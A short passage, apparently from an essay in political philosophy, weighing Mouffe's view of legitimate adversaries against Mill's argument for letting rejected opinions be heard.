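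This reply narrows the dispute, since Mouffe's adversaries also need to recognise each other as legitimate. But somebody still has to decide which values fall outside the limits, and people who hold those values will see the decision as another victory for the majority. Mill would let them speak anyway, because a rejected opinion may be true or partly true, and even a false one makes the majority remember the reasons for its own view. An organiser who followed his advice would publish the strongest objections to the narrow law alongside the result.
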